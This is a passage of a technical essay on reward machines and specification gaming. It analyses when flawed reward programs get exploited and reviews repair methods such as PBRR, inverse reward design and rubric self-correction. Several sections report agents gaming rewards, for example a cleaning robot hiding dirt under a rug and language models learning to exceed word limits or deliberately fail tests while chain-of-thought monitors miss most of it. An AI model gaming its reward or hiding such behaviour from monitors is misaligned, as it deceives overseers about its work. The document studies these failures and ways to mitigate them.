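The remedies also differ, with the first row requiring a recalibrated sensor, the second an added label and the third a corrected program. If the agent always recalibrated its sensor, it would learn to ignore a real obstacle whenever the program was at fault.

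Even correcting the reward can cause a contradiction. Suppose the designer whose program left out d adds the missing check. The route b, c used to give a reward of 1 and now gives 0. JIRP never deletes old counterexamples, so its stored traces now contradict each other and the search for a machine fails. The designer would also have to clear the stored traces.

### Learning from uncertain labels

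Methods for noisy labels resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the labels may be wrong and that the rewards, or at least the outcome of the episode, are correct.

The algorithm of Verginis and colleagues extends JIRP with a probability for each label in each cell, which it updates from sensor readings by Bayes' rule. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 20% of empty cells, and the agent initially gives a cell a 50% probability of containing an obstacle. One alarm raises that probability to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. The agent uses every label whose probability is at least 50%. When the probabilities have changed enough, it discards its hypothesis, stored traces and q-values, and starts again. The convergence theorem assumes that all the labels are correct from some episode onwards, and it requires episodes as long as those in JIRP's theorem.

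Verginis and colleagues tested this on the floor plans of 75 houses, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. The algorithm inferred a reward machine for every house with each of four sensor models, and the median number of steps to convergence ranged from 40,100 to 48,900 across the models. For comparison, the researchers also gave the agent random labels that it never updated. They excluded 12 houses from this comparison because inference took unreasonably long, and the median for the rest was 189,900 steps. On a harder task, the agent with fixed random labels did not infer a reward machine.

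In an experiment in a 12-by-9 office, an agent whose sensor was always right and an agent whose sensor was always wrong both needed a median of 776,000 steps. The second agent did just as well because it had the correct error rates for its sensor, so it could reverse every reading. Similarly, a reward signal that was always reversed would not harm an agent that knew the corruption function. But the agent needs some source for the error rates, and if the corruption function is unknown, the No Free Lunch theorem applies again. A sensor that gives an alarm equally often with and without an obstacle provides no information, even to an agent that knows the error rates.

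In an October 2026 paper, Parac and colleagues keep the uncertainty about labels instead of settling on the most probable ones. This uncertainty can be large even with a good sensor. In one of their examples, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee. Most readings come from cells without coffee, so there are enough false alarms that the probability of coffee after a detection is just 65%. A mismatch between a trace and the hypothesis may then mean only that the sensor was wrong, which makes ordinary counterexamples unreliable.

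Their method, Prob-IRM, changes two steps of the loop. It draws ten possible label sequences from each uncertain trace, then searches for a simple machine that explains most, but not necessarily all, of them. It also waits for evidence to accumulate before revising the machine. After each episode, it calculates −log p, where p is the probability that the current machine gives to the actual outcome. It revises the machine only when the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p of about 55%.

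In their main experiments, Parac and colleagues mostly added noise only to the sensor for the first event in the task. Prob-IRM solved two coffee-delivery tasks at all three noise levels, including 80% detection accuracy. On a task with four locations to visit in order, it succeeded at 90% accuracy but did worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that assumes sensor readings are correct did well on these tasks without noise but much worse with it.

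With 80% sensors, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three locations, less well on four, and mostly failed on five. That is plausible, since if each detection is right 80% of the time, three in a row are all right about half the time and five in a row only a third of the time.

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always knows whether the episode has ended and whether it has reached the goal. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a person, can judge accurately whether the task is complete. The office program that omits d can't judge this accurately. When it reports success for an unsigned letter, Prob-IRM can attribute the report to d being unnecessary or to the sensor missing a visit to d, but not to the success being false. If the program rarely makes this mistake, the method may correctly keep d in the machine, but only because it treats the mistake as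 sensor noise. It will probably drop d if the mistake is common.

### Flaws that the labels can express

Better labels can also remove the warning. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* mentions that if the user can't provide labels, each step through the environment can serve as its own label. In the coffee grid, the two routes would then have different label sequences, and the contradiction would disappear. A machine could reproduce every reward by treating every obstacle except the one above the office as spoiling the delivery. This solves the problem if the sensor was at fault, but if the program was at fault, the agent has learned the flaw and the only sign of it is gone.

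Contradictions arise only when the emitted reward depends on something that the labels leave out. The reward from the program that omits d depends only on b and c. The agent detects both, so it will never see a contradiction or any noise in the rewards. The same is true if the program requires an unnecessary stop or the wrong order of stops. A designer can easily make such mistakes when writing the reward rule in terms of the same events that the agent has as labels.

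An agent might suspect a flaw if the rule it learns looks odd. For example, a learner that prefers simple machines could flag an exception for a single cell. But in the office, the flawed rule needs two states and the intended one needs three, so a preference for simplicity favours the flaw. An unnecessary stop at e would make the machine more complicated, but so does the visit to d that the designer wants, so complexity alone doesn't show which stop is unnecessary.

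## What does this imply for specification gaming?

An office agent may skip the manager's desk because its hypothesis wrongly predicts a reward for delivering unsigned letters, or because the reward program does reward them. In both cases, an observer sees the agent walk straight from the printer to the post room on its first trip. The observer can distinguish the two cases only when the agent arrives and the program either rewards it or doesn't.

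### Rewards that fail to arrive

In the simpler office, suppose the designer intends a reward of 1 for reaching c after visiting b and then d, but the agent's hypothesis gives 1 for any c after b. If the program checks for d, an agent that skips d receives 0 where its hypothesis predicted 1. This counterexample makes the agent revise its hypothesis, and it will eventually learn to visit d. If the program omits the check, the agent receives the predicted 1 and carries on without revising anything. Only the second case is specification gaming, because in the first the policy exploited an error in the agent's own hypothesis.

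The loop is good at catching exploitation of the hypothesis, because the search for reward leads the agent straight to the mistake. A route with too high a predicted reward looks attractive, so the agent takes it and finds out. Errors in the other direction can last much longer:

| Error on some route | Effect on the policy | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is higher than the emitted reward | draws the agent to the route | corrects the error once the reward fails to arrive |
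| The hypothesis is lower than the emitted reward | keeps the agent away | corrects the error only if exploration leads there |
| The emitted reward is higher than the intended one | draws the agent to the route | nothing, because the reward arrives |
| The emitted reward is lower than the intended one | keeps the agent away | nothing, even if the agent explores the route |

JIRP also has a quicker correction than revising the machine. Its q-update for the current machine state uses the reward received, so the value of the shortcut starts to fall after the first unrewarded trip. However, the extra updates from predicted rewards can keep that value up even though the reward doesn't exist. This can continue for a while because Xu and colleagues add counterexamples in batches to save computing time.

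A counterexample doesn't always end the bad behaviour. Suppose the program gives 1 for a signed letter and 0.6 for an unsigned one, but the agent expects 1 for both. After a counterexample, the agent lowers its prediction for unsigned letters to 0.6. The shortcut is still worth 0.6 × 0.531, or about 0.319, against 0.282 for the full route, so the agent goes on skipping the desk. It had been exploiting both its own overestimate and the program's mistaken reward for unsigned letters, and the loop corrected only the overestimate.

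All this depends on the agent trying out its plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that plan with an imperfect model of how their actions change the world. It calls the model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. Such models go wrong where data are scarce, and an agent that trains entirely inside one cannot correct it by trial and error.

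The paper also limits how bad the reversals can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation distance), no two policies can be reversed by more than δ/(1 − γ)² in both rankings. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1, and the best possible return is 10. Reward errors compound less. If a reward hypothesis is never off by more than η per step, the predicted and actual returns of any policy differ by at most η/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for η = 0.01 and the same γ. This also limits the reversals. An agent with a nearly correct reward hypothesis can therefore exploit its own mistakes only slightly, at least over short horizons.

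### When is a pair of rewards hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether improving a policy by one reward could make it worse by another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the reward functions R₁ and R₂. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

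J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is *unhackable*. In the office where the program omits d, let R₁ be the emitted reward and R₂ the intended one, and let π be the full route and π′ the shortcut. The full route scores 0.282 under both rewards, while the shortcut scores 0.531 under R₁ and 0 under R₂. The pair is hackable because switching from π to π′ raises the emitted reward and lowers the intended one.

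Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward is *trivial* on Π if every policy in Π has the same return, and two rewards are *equivalent* on Π if they rank its policies in the same order. According to the paper's main theorem, large policy sets allow nothing else:

- If Π contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π.

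Roughly, Π contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. This is true of the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer considers only agents that perform well or rarely act at random.

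Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant. Taken literally, that would make a reward function hackable relative to a copy of itself with every value doubled. The theorem in the text also allows for equivalent rewards, a case the abstract omits and the one designers hope for. A program that gives a reward of 10 wherever the designer intends 1 has a signal error of 9 on every successful delivery, but it ranks all policies correctly, so an agent cannot game it.

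They are also what the loop produces. Once the hypothesis matches the emitted reward on every attainable sequence, the two are equivalent, and the agent can no longer gain by one while losing by the other. Before that, they are usually hackable, and the agent may exploit its own hypothesis. The loop has no effect on whether the emitted and intended rewards are hackable, since it changes neither. (The theorem covers only finite environments and Markovian rewards, so the environment's state has to include the reward machine's.)

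The proof rests on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Plot every policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Each reward function then slopes uphill in one fixed direction. Unless two rewards slope the same way or one of them is flat, some small step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. If the policy set has room for small steps in every direction, that step leads to a policy on which the two rewards disagree.

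A smaller policy set may not contain such a step. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room, it has eight policies, and the two rewards never rank two of them in opposite orders.

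The pair becomes hackable if the robot can also choose the probability of cleaning each room. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic half the time, is worth 1.5 under the owner's reward but only 0.5 under the proxy. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable even with the original eight policies, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

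For finite policy sets, Skalse and colleagues prove the more hopeful result that for any reward function there is another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it, and unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, the visit counts always lie on one line, and any two non-trivial rewards either agree on which policy is better, which makes them equivalent, or disagree, which makes them hackable.

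The finite case is relevant to JIRP because an agent that takes the action that looks best, except for random exploration at a fixed rate, has only finitely many policies to choose from if we ignore ties. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable reward exists, and the office program is hackable even with just two routes. A guarantee of unhackability also covers only the policies in its policy set, and the set in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains two.

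None of this shows that an agent will game a hackable reward, because a reward counts as hackable if any harmful improvement exists, however small or hard to find. The definition is also symmetrical, so it includes behaviour that the designer would love but that scores badly on the proxy, though Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

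In some experiments of this kind, the true reward rose at first and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An agent with an accurate hypothesis about the proxy would have predicted the proxy rewards correctly before and after the collapse.

### A pit that pays

The teaching tool in *Q-Learning Lab* is small enough that one can calculate when a wrong reward changes the best policy. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. The goal is eight steps away and pays 10, each ordinary step costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally costs 10, but students can change that number to any reward R. The nearest pit is four steps away. The two destinations are then worth:

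- goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.603 ≈ 6.38
- pit: 0.95³ × R − 0.285

The pit is the better choice if R is above about 7.774.

| Reward at the pit | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best policy | What q-learning learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (default) | −8.86 | 6.38 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | goal | pit, with all ten random seeds |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | pit | pit, with all ten random seeds |

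At +20, the agent games the reward in the full sense, because heading for the pit earns the most under the reward as written. The +5 case only looks like gaming, because the agent gets 4.00 when it could get 6.38 under the same flawed reward. The problem there is exploration, since the pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode before the agent can discover anything better.

Both edits are signal errors, and both make the written and intended rewards a hackable pair. An agent that wanders forever has a return of −2, which the intended reward ranks above falling into a pit and each edited reward ranks below it. But only the +20 edit changes which policy is best, so neither a signal error nor hackability is enough to make an optimal agent misbehave.

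A counterexample loop wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because an agent could predict the +5 correctly every time and still keep walking into the pit. A comparison with the best policy for the written reward did distinguish them. That policy is easy to compute for 25 cells but usually infeasible to compute in a large environment.

### Dirt under the rug

In that exercise, somebody deliberately put a reward in the pit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a flaw that a designer might more easily overlook. A robot in a 5-by-5 grid can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The intended reward counts deliveries to the bin. A cheap sensor instead counts the cells that look clean, up to 24, including those where a rug covers the dirt.

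Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, each with four pieces of dirt. One covered everything and scored 24.0 on the sensor with no deliveries. The other carried the dirt to the bin and scored 23.9 with an average of 3.6 deliveries. The sensor reading was therefore almost useless for telling the two policies apart.

A neural network trained for 500 episodes on changes in the sensor reading, plus some navigation hints, ended with a reading of 23 and no deliveries. It had covered two pieces of dirt. Since the reading starts at 20, it must also have picked up a third piece and never delivered it. (The paper's later accounting gives a total gain of 2 for this run, which doesn't fit a final reading of 23.)

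In this grid, one can state the signal error exactly. Each piece of dirt that disappears from view adds 1 to the emitted reward, and the robot has either delivered it, covered it or failed to deliver it before time ran out. So over any episode,

total emitted reward = total intended reward + pieces covered + pieces picked up but not delivered

The last two terms are the signal error summed over the episode. A second agent, which Osei trained with a penalty on these terms, reached the same sensor reading of 23 without covering anything and made two deliveries.

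The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, training gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the baseline. Both agents trained on a single fixed layout, so the experiment shows that gaming can arise easily, but not how often it does.

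Neither agent had an explicit hypothesis about the reward. Suppose we added a counterexample loop and started it with the intended rule, which gives 1 for each delivery. The first delivery would refute this rule even if the robot behaved as intended, because the sensor reading goes up when the robot picks up the dirt and stays the same when the dirt goes into the bin. A one-state machine that gives 1 for picking up or covering dirt and 0 for delivering it would predict every reward. In the office, by contrast, the designer's machine survived as long as the agent took the intended route.

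### Does an accurate model speed up gaming?

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, JIRP reached optimal policies while learners without a reward machine were still far short of them. The algorithm does not depend on whether the rewards are what the designer wanted, so it should also be faster than those learners at finding the optimal policy for a flawed reward, and that policy may game the reward.

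That is plausible, but it is an inference rather than an experimental result. 

None of the experiments with JIRP, AFRAI-RL, AdvisoRL or LARL-RM used a deliberately flawed reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* added noise to the rewards, and Verginis and colleagues made the labels uncertain, but in both cases the underlying reward was correct for the task.

The speed-up may also be smaller for gaming than for doing the task as intended. JIRP's biggest advantage came in the driving task, where the agent had to remember what kind of road it was on and whether it had already stopped. But many flaws make a task simpler. For example, the office program that omits d needs a two-state machine instead of a three-state one, so it is easier for an agent without a reward machine. Osei's network and the q-learner in the pit grid both found their exploits without an explicit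 model of the reward. A reward machine would probably help most with complicated loopholes, such as one that requires several steps in the right order.

Faster optimisation does not always hurt the designer either. When the reward for the pit was +5, Q-learning ended up in the pit, while value iteration, which had the exact rewards and a map, went to the goal. Better knowledge of a wrong reward led to the intended behaviour in that case, but it led to the pit when the reward was +20.

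*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues more broadly that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed, flawed objective that scores only outcomes is dangerous because it is competent. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will probably do little damage, because even writing a change that gets accepted takes some skill. A highly capable agent could do far more harm. The paper also argues that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still yield valuable results.

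This only partly supports the worry about accurate models. The agent in the paper's theory knows its environment and can find the best policy for its proxy reward. A reward machine provides only knowledge of the reward, so an agent that has an exact one may still be bad at getting the reward.

### Language models trained on flawed rewards

When developers train a language model to write code, they can use a set of tests as the reward program. If the tests miss a requirement, that is the same kind of fault as the missing check for d. A benchmark only scores finished models, so faulty tests in it can mislead people about how good a model is, but the model doesn't learn from them unless someone also uses them in training.

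*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* compares training on sound and flawed rewards directly, with three language models and three tasks. The prompts were the same for both rewards, and each figure averages three runs:

| Task | Sound reward pays for | Flawed reward pays for | Hacking after sound reward | Hacking after flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a word limit | staying within the limit | exceeding it | 0% | 100% |
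| Judging two answers that people like equally | equal scores | favouring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Writing code | passing all ten tests | passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

On average, 5% of outputs counted as hacking after training on the sound rewards and 87% after training on the flawed ones. Since only the reward differed, this is strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the change. For code, the measure also counts a genuine attempt to pass every test as hacking if the program fails one, so the rate of 11–15% doesn't show that the soundly trained models were gaming anything. The sound reward for code is also imperfect, because a wrong program can pass ten tests.

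Stating the intent in the prompt didn't stop the models from learning to violate it. In the word-limit task, the limit was in every prompt, and all three models learned to exceed it every time. Without the limit in the prompt, they exceeded it 100%, 100% and 66% of the time. As with the office agent that started with the designer's own machine, training on the rewards overrode a correct description of the task.

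The experiment provides weaker evidence about how often ordinary flaws lead to gaming, because its flawed rewards conflict unusually strongly with the sound ones. In the word-limit and coding tasks, no output can earn both rewards. An incomplete test suite in normal use still rewards a correct program, so a model gains from gaming it only if a wrong program is easier to produce. The researchers also found that a second model reading the trained models' written reasoning missed most of the hacking.

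The same paper comes close to testing whether an explicit model of a flawed reward helps a language model exploit it. The researchers showed another language model some outputs and their rewards from the first training run, and asked it to describe what earned high rewards. Its descriptions were often accurate. In one, it wrote that high rewards went to responses over the 1,351-word limit. The researchers then retrained the original models from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of the samples. Unlike a JIRP hypothesis, the description stayed fixed during training.

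The final hacking rate was 79% with the description and 87% without it. Most of the difference comes from one model on the word-limit task, whose rate fell from 100% to 45%. Excluding that case, the averages are about 84% with the description and 85% without it, so the description made little difference to the final rate elsewhere. The paper's main text doesn't compare how quickly the models reached those rates.

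Another of its experiments offers some evidence of a head start. In it, an untrained model continued from reasoning written by the trained models. On the coding task, reasoning from the models trained with a description raised the untrained model's hacking rate by 28 percentage points more than reasoning from the other models did. In some of that reasoning, the trained model had written outright that the program should contain a bug. On the word-limit task, the two kinds of reasoning had almost the same effect, and on the judging task, the untrained model often just copied a score already in the reasoning.

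## Can information from outside the reward signal correct it?

In the office where the program omits d, a person who sees the agent post an unsigned letter has information that no number of rewards would reveal. JIRP only checks its hypothesis against the emitted reward and revises the hypothesis when they disagree, so it cannot use this information. The methods below compare the reward with outside evidence, then revise the reward or stop taking it literally.

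### Repairing a written reward

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a reward function that somebody has written and learns a correction to add to it. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the repaired reward is

R(s, a, s′) = E(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where E is the written reward and g is the correction, which starts at 0 and which a neural network later learns. The perfect correction would be g = I − E, which is the signal error with its sign reversed. Learning g can be much easier than learning the whole reward, because a written reward may be wrong about only a few steps.

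The outside evidence consists of a person's preferences between *trajectories*, which are records of the states and actions in an episode. PBRR also needs a *reference policy* for comparison, such as one that imitates a handful of human demonstrations. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect k trajectories from this policy and k from the reference policy.
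3. Ask the person which trajectory she prefers in each of the k² pairs.
4. Fit a new g to all the preferences collected so far.

To fit g, PBRR needs a formula that connects rewards with preferences. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where R(τ) is the discounted sum of rewards along τ. In the office, the intended return is 0.282 for the full route and 0 for the shortcut, so the model gives a probability of only 57% that the designer prefers the full route. If she valued a signed letter at 100 instead of 1, the probability would be practically 100%. The size of the rewards therefore also represents how consistently she chooses.

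Suppose she prefers the full route. The written reward ranks the shortcut higher, by 0.531 to 0.282, so g must either raise the return of the full route or lower that of the shortcut. Her answer doesn't settle which. PBRR favours the second option through its training objective, which it tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is large when the repaired reward predicts the preferences badly.
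- L⁺ covers the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², so it discourages any correction there.
- L⁻ covers the other pairs. It is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory only.

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of corrections along τ. A correction incurs no extra penalty only on trajectories that the person rejected in a misranked pair. This suits rewards that are too high, which according to the paper account for most known examples of reward hacking. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they shrink as such pairs accumulate, which lets PBRR also learn to raise rewards.

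An imperfect correction can still change the agent's behaviour. The intended reward for an unsigned letter is 0, but the full route becomes the better choice once g lowers that reward below about 0.53. However, g can treat signed and unsigned letters differently only if the state records whether the agent has visited d.

### How well the repair works

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the written reward was known to lead agents astray:

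| Task | Fault in the written reward | What an agent trained on it does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | puts the cost of treatment first | saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Merging motorway traffic | counts average speed instead of commuting time | blocks the on-ramp so that traffic on the motorway stays fast | 361 |
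| Watering tomatoes | also pays for standing at a sprinkler, from where the tomatoes look watered | goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

After two rounds of repair, PBRR scored much higher on the intended reward than every baseline on three tasks. On the traffic task, it matched the best baseline, which learned a reward from preferences alone. By the end, PBRR had matched or beaten every baseline on all four tasks, and its policies also beat the reference policies. These main results come from three runs per method. In a follow-up with nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each of the four preference-learning baselines in at least one round on every task except traffic. None of those baselines was ever significantly better than PBRR once PBRR had received some preferences.

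The tomato task shows why the baselines performed poorly. People preferred trajectories with more visits to tomatoes, so the baseline that learned its reward from preferences alone learned to reward every visit, and its agent stayed at a single tomato. Another baseline corrected the written reward, as PBRR does, but compared only trajectories from its own policy. These all headed for the sprinkler, so it learned to reward visiting the three tomatoes on the way there and never found the rest.

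PBRR did about as well when a randomly initialised policy replaced the reference policy. In the tomato task, however, it did not recover when a random function replaced the written reward, so the written reward contributed information about the task even though it was flawed.

It is less clear how practical this would be. Two rounds of the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons, which no public-health expert is likely to make one at a time. Each round has only 158 different trajectories, so sorting them into good and bad might be quicker. The researchers concede that collecting so many preferences from experts would cost too much. They instead generated all the preferences from the intended reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the outside evidence was correct apart from random noise. Performance in the tomato task got worse when they weakened the simulated person's preferences by halving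 every difference in return.

In the insulin task, the repaired reward also stopped working when a new agent trained on it for much longer than the agents had during the repair, so some exploitable error must have remained.

The first of PBRR's two theoretical guarantees is for a version that deliberately explores policies it is uncertain about. If the intended return is a weighted sum of known features and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the total intended reward lost over T rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The experiments didn't use this kind of exploration, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

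The second guarantee is that if training produces the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the intended reward. The guarantee requires error-free preferences based on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal decisions. The paper says this analysis covers its experiments, but they used noisy preferences based on total reward.

Doing as well as the reference policy may also not be worth much. Suppose the designer values an unsigned letter at 0.4 instead of 0, and the reference policy never delivers anything. She then prefers the shortcut to the reference every time. The written reward already ranks the two that way, so PBRR does not change it. The agent never visits the manager's desk, although the designer values the full route (0.282) more than the shortcut (0.213). PBRR can find this fault only if someone shows her a trajectory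 that includes a signature.

### What the designer had in mind

Inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what she wants. The outside information is the environment she wrote it for, so no one needs to watch the agent. The method assumes that her probability of writing a given reward function is proportional to exp(βV). Here V is the return, under the reward she intends, of the behaviour that the function produces in that environment, and a higher β represents a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then uses the function she wrote to assign probabilities to the rewards she might have intended.

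Take β = 10, and suppose the designer chooses between a program that checks for d and one that doesn't. Before seeing her program, the agent gives even odds on whether d matters to her. She then supplies the program without the check:

| Building she wrote it for | Chance of leaving out the check if d matters | Chance if d doesn't matter | Probability that d matters, given the program |
|---|---|---|---|
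| Every route from b to c passes the desk | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A shortcut avoids the desk | 6% | 92% | 6% |

With the returns used earlier, visiting the desk was worthwhile if the probability was above about 47%. In a new building with a shortcut, the agent should therefore visit the desk in the first case but not in the second, even though the emitted reward is the same in both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had considered dirt, grass and a target but forgotten lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava when it appeared on a new map. With inverse reward design, the robot chose routes that would do well under the worst of several plausible reward functions, and mostly avoided the lava. It did less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake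 lava for the target.

The method's candidate rewards have to include one close to the intended reward, and the tests assumed that designers' mistakes are simple and have no systematic bias. The robot's caution can also make it miss good outcomes, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

### Explanations, rewritten rubrics and patches

An explanation of why a trajectory is bad provides more information than a preference alone. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) presents ITERS, a method that corrects the reward using a person's judgements of whole trajectories and explanations for them. ITERS creates more feedback from each judgement by randomising the features that the explanation doesn't mention. If the designer rejected the route b, c "because there was no visit to d", ITERS could vary the exact path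 and apply her verdict to all the variants.

A handful of trajectories was enough to correct the reward in three tasks, whereas PBRR used hundreds or thousands of comparisons. However, the feedback was simulated, and the method allows only a few types of explanation. It also relies on the person identifying the right features. If she mistakenly blamed the agent's speed for the missing signature, the extra examples would repeat her mistake.

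*Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) takes this outside information from a language model's own understanding of the task. The model receives a task and a *rubric*, a written set of grading criteria, into which the experimenter has inserted a loophole. It writes an answer, critiques it using the rubric, rewrites the rubric, and answers again using the new version. The model's weights don't change.

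In the writing tasks, the loophole was a promise of the maximum score for including an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant" in a film review. Five models used the word in 59% of their first answers on average, and in 3% after the rubric was rewritten. Telling them not to game the rubric lowered the rate only to about 42%. In a smaller test with coding agents, the rate fell from 69% to 0%.

These effects are large, but the loopholes were easy to recognise as foreign to the rubric. In the writing tasks, the example loophole also carried a notice that it was internal and not for release, and the rewriting prompt asked for a rubric to use with other language models. A model might leave out the loophole just to respect that notice, without recognising it as a flaw. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler. If a rubric for office letters omits signatures, nothing in it looks out of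 place, so a model would have to know already that such letters need signing.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make local repairs to a reward that a neural network has learned from demonstrations. An outside check identifies states where the reward is too high, and each accepted finding becomes a *patch*. The patched reward in state s is

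r₀(s) − λS(s), limited to the range from 0 to a fixed maximum

where r₀ is the learned reward, λ sets the strength of the patches, and S(s) is their combined effect, from 0 to 1. The effect of a patch fades with distance from its centre, measured in the network's internal representation of states. If σ is the patch's width, the effect falls to 61% of its peak at a distance of σ and to 14% at 2σ. Before accepting a patch, the system checks that it doesn't lower the reward for demonstrated behaviour.

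The main test used five simulated bodies that learn to move, and patching had the highest average score of the methods compared on three of them. The largest gain over the unpatched reward was on a four-legged "ant", from 3,974 to 4,816, but scores varied a lot between the five runs. The check flagged states outside the range seen in the demonstrations. Because the reward was learned from the same demonstrations, the check couldn't reveal mistakes in them.

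A second set of experiments did use new information, namely rules that an operator wrote. When eight simulated robots shared a corridor, patches for a rule about keeping their distance cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. In another task with the ant, the rules conflicted with both the demonstrations and the rewards for moving forward, and patches reduced the share of rule violations only from 88% to 80%. Penalising the ant directly whenever it broke a rule reduced that share to below 2%, but the ant then made much less progress. Patches can be too weak when another reward still encourages the forbidden behaviour.

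### The outside evidence can be wrong too

Sceptics can repeat their original argument, this time about preferences. PBRR revises the reward until it agrees with a person's preferences, so if those preferences are wrong, it learns them anyway. Suppose the office program correctly checks for d, and the reference policy takes the shortcut. A supervisor who sees only the post room and a clock will prefer the shortcut because the letter arrives sooner. PBRR will then lower the reward for signed letters, changing a correct program much as the original loop discarded a correct hypothesis.

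*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's choices. To do so, it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. If that model is wrong, the method can infer the wrong reward function even when the person knows exactly what she wants. A common model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βV). Here V is the option's discounted return, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option.

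Suppose the designer demonstrates the office task herself on many days. She can deliver a signed letter in 13 steps (worth 1 to her), deliver an unsigned one in 7 steps (worth 0.4), or leave the letter where it is (worth 0). With β = 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, she chooses these options about 80%, 20% and 0.3% of the time. A program infers her rewards from these frequencies, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 then plans with them:

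| What the program assumes about her | Inferred reward, signed | Inferred reward, unsigned | Agent's return, full route | Agent's return, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.4 | 0.282 | 0.213 |
| She chooses less consistently (β = 10) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.565 | 0.425 |
| She is more patient (discount factor 0.99) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

The mistake about consistency is harmless because it doubles every reward, which doesn't change any ranking. The mistake about patience makes the agent skip the desk. The program assumes she is more patient than she is, so that six extra steps should hardly matter to her. It therefore infers from her occasional shortcuts that she values an unsigned letter 71% as much as a signed one, when the true figure is 40%.

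Giving the agent the same discount factor of 0.99 would only hide the problem. The agent would take the full route in this office, as she usually does. But in another building it would accept a detour of up to 34 steps for a signature, while she would accept at most 8.

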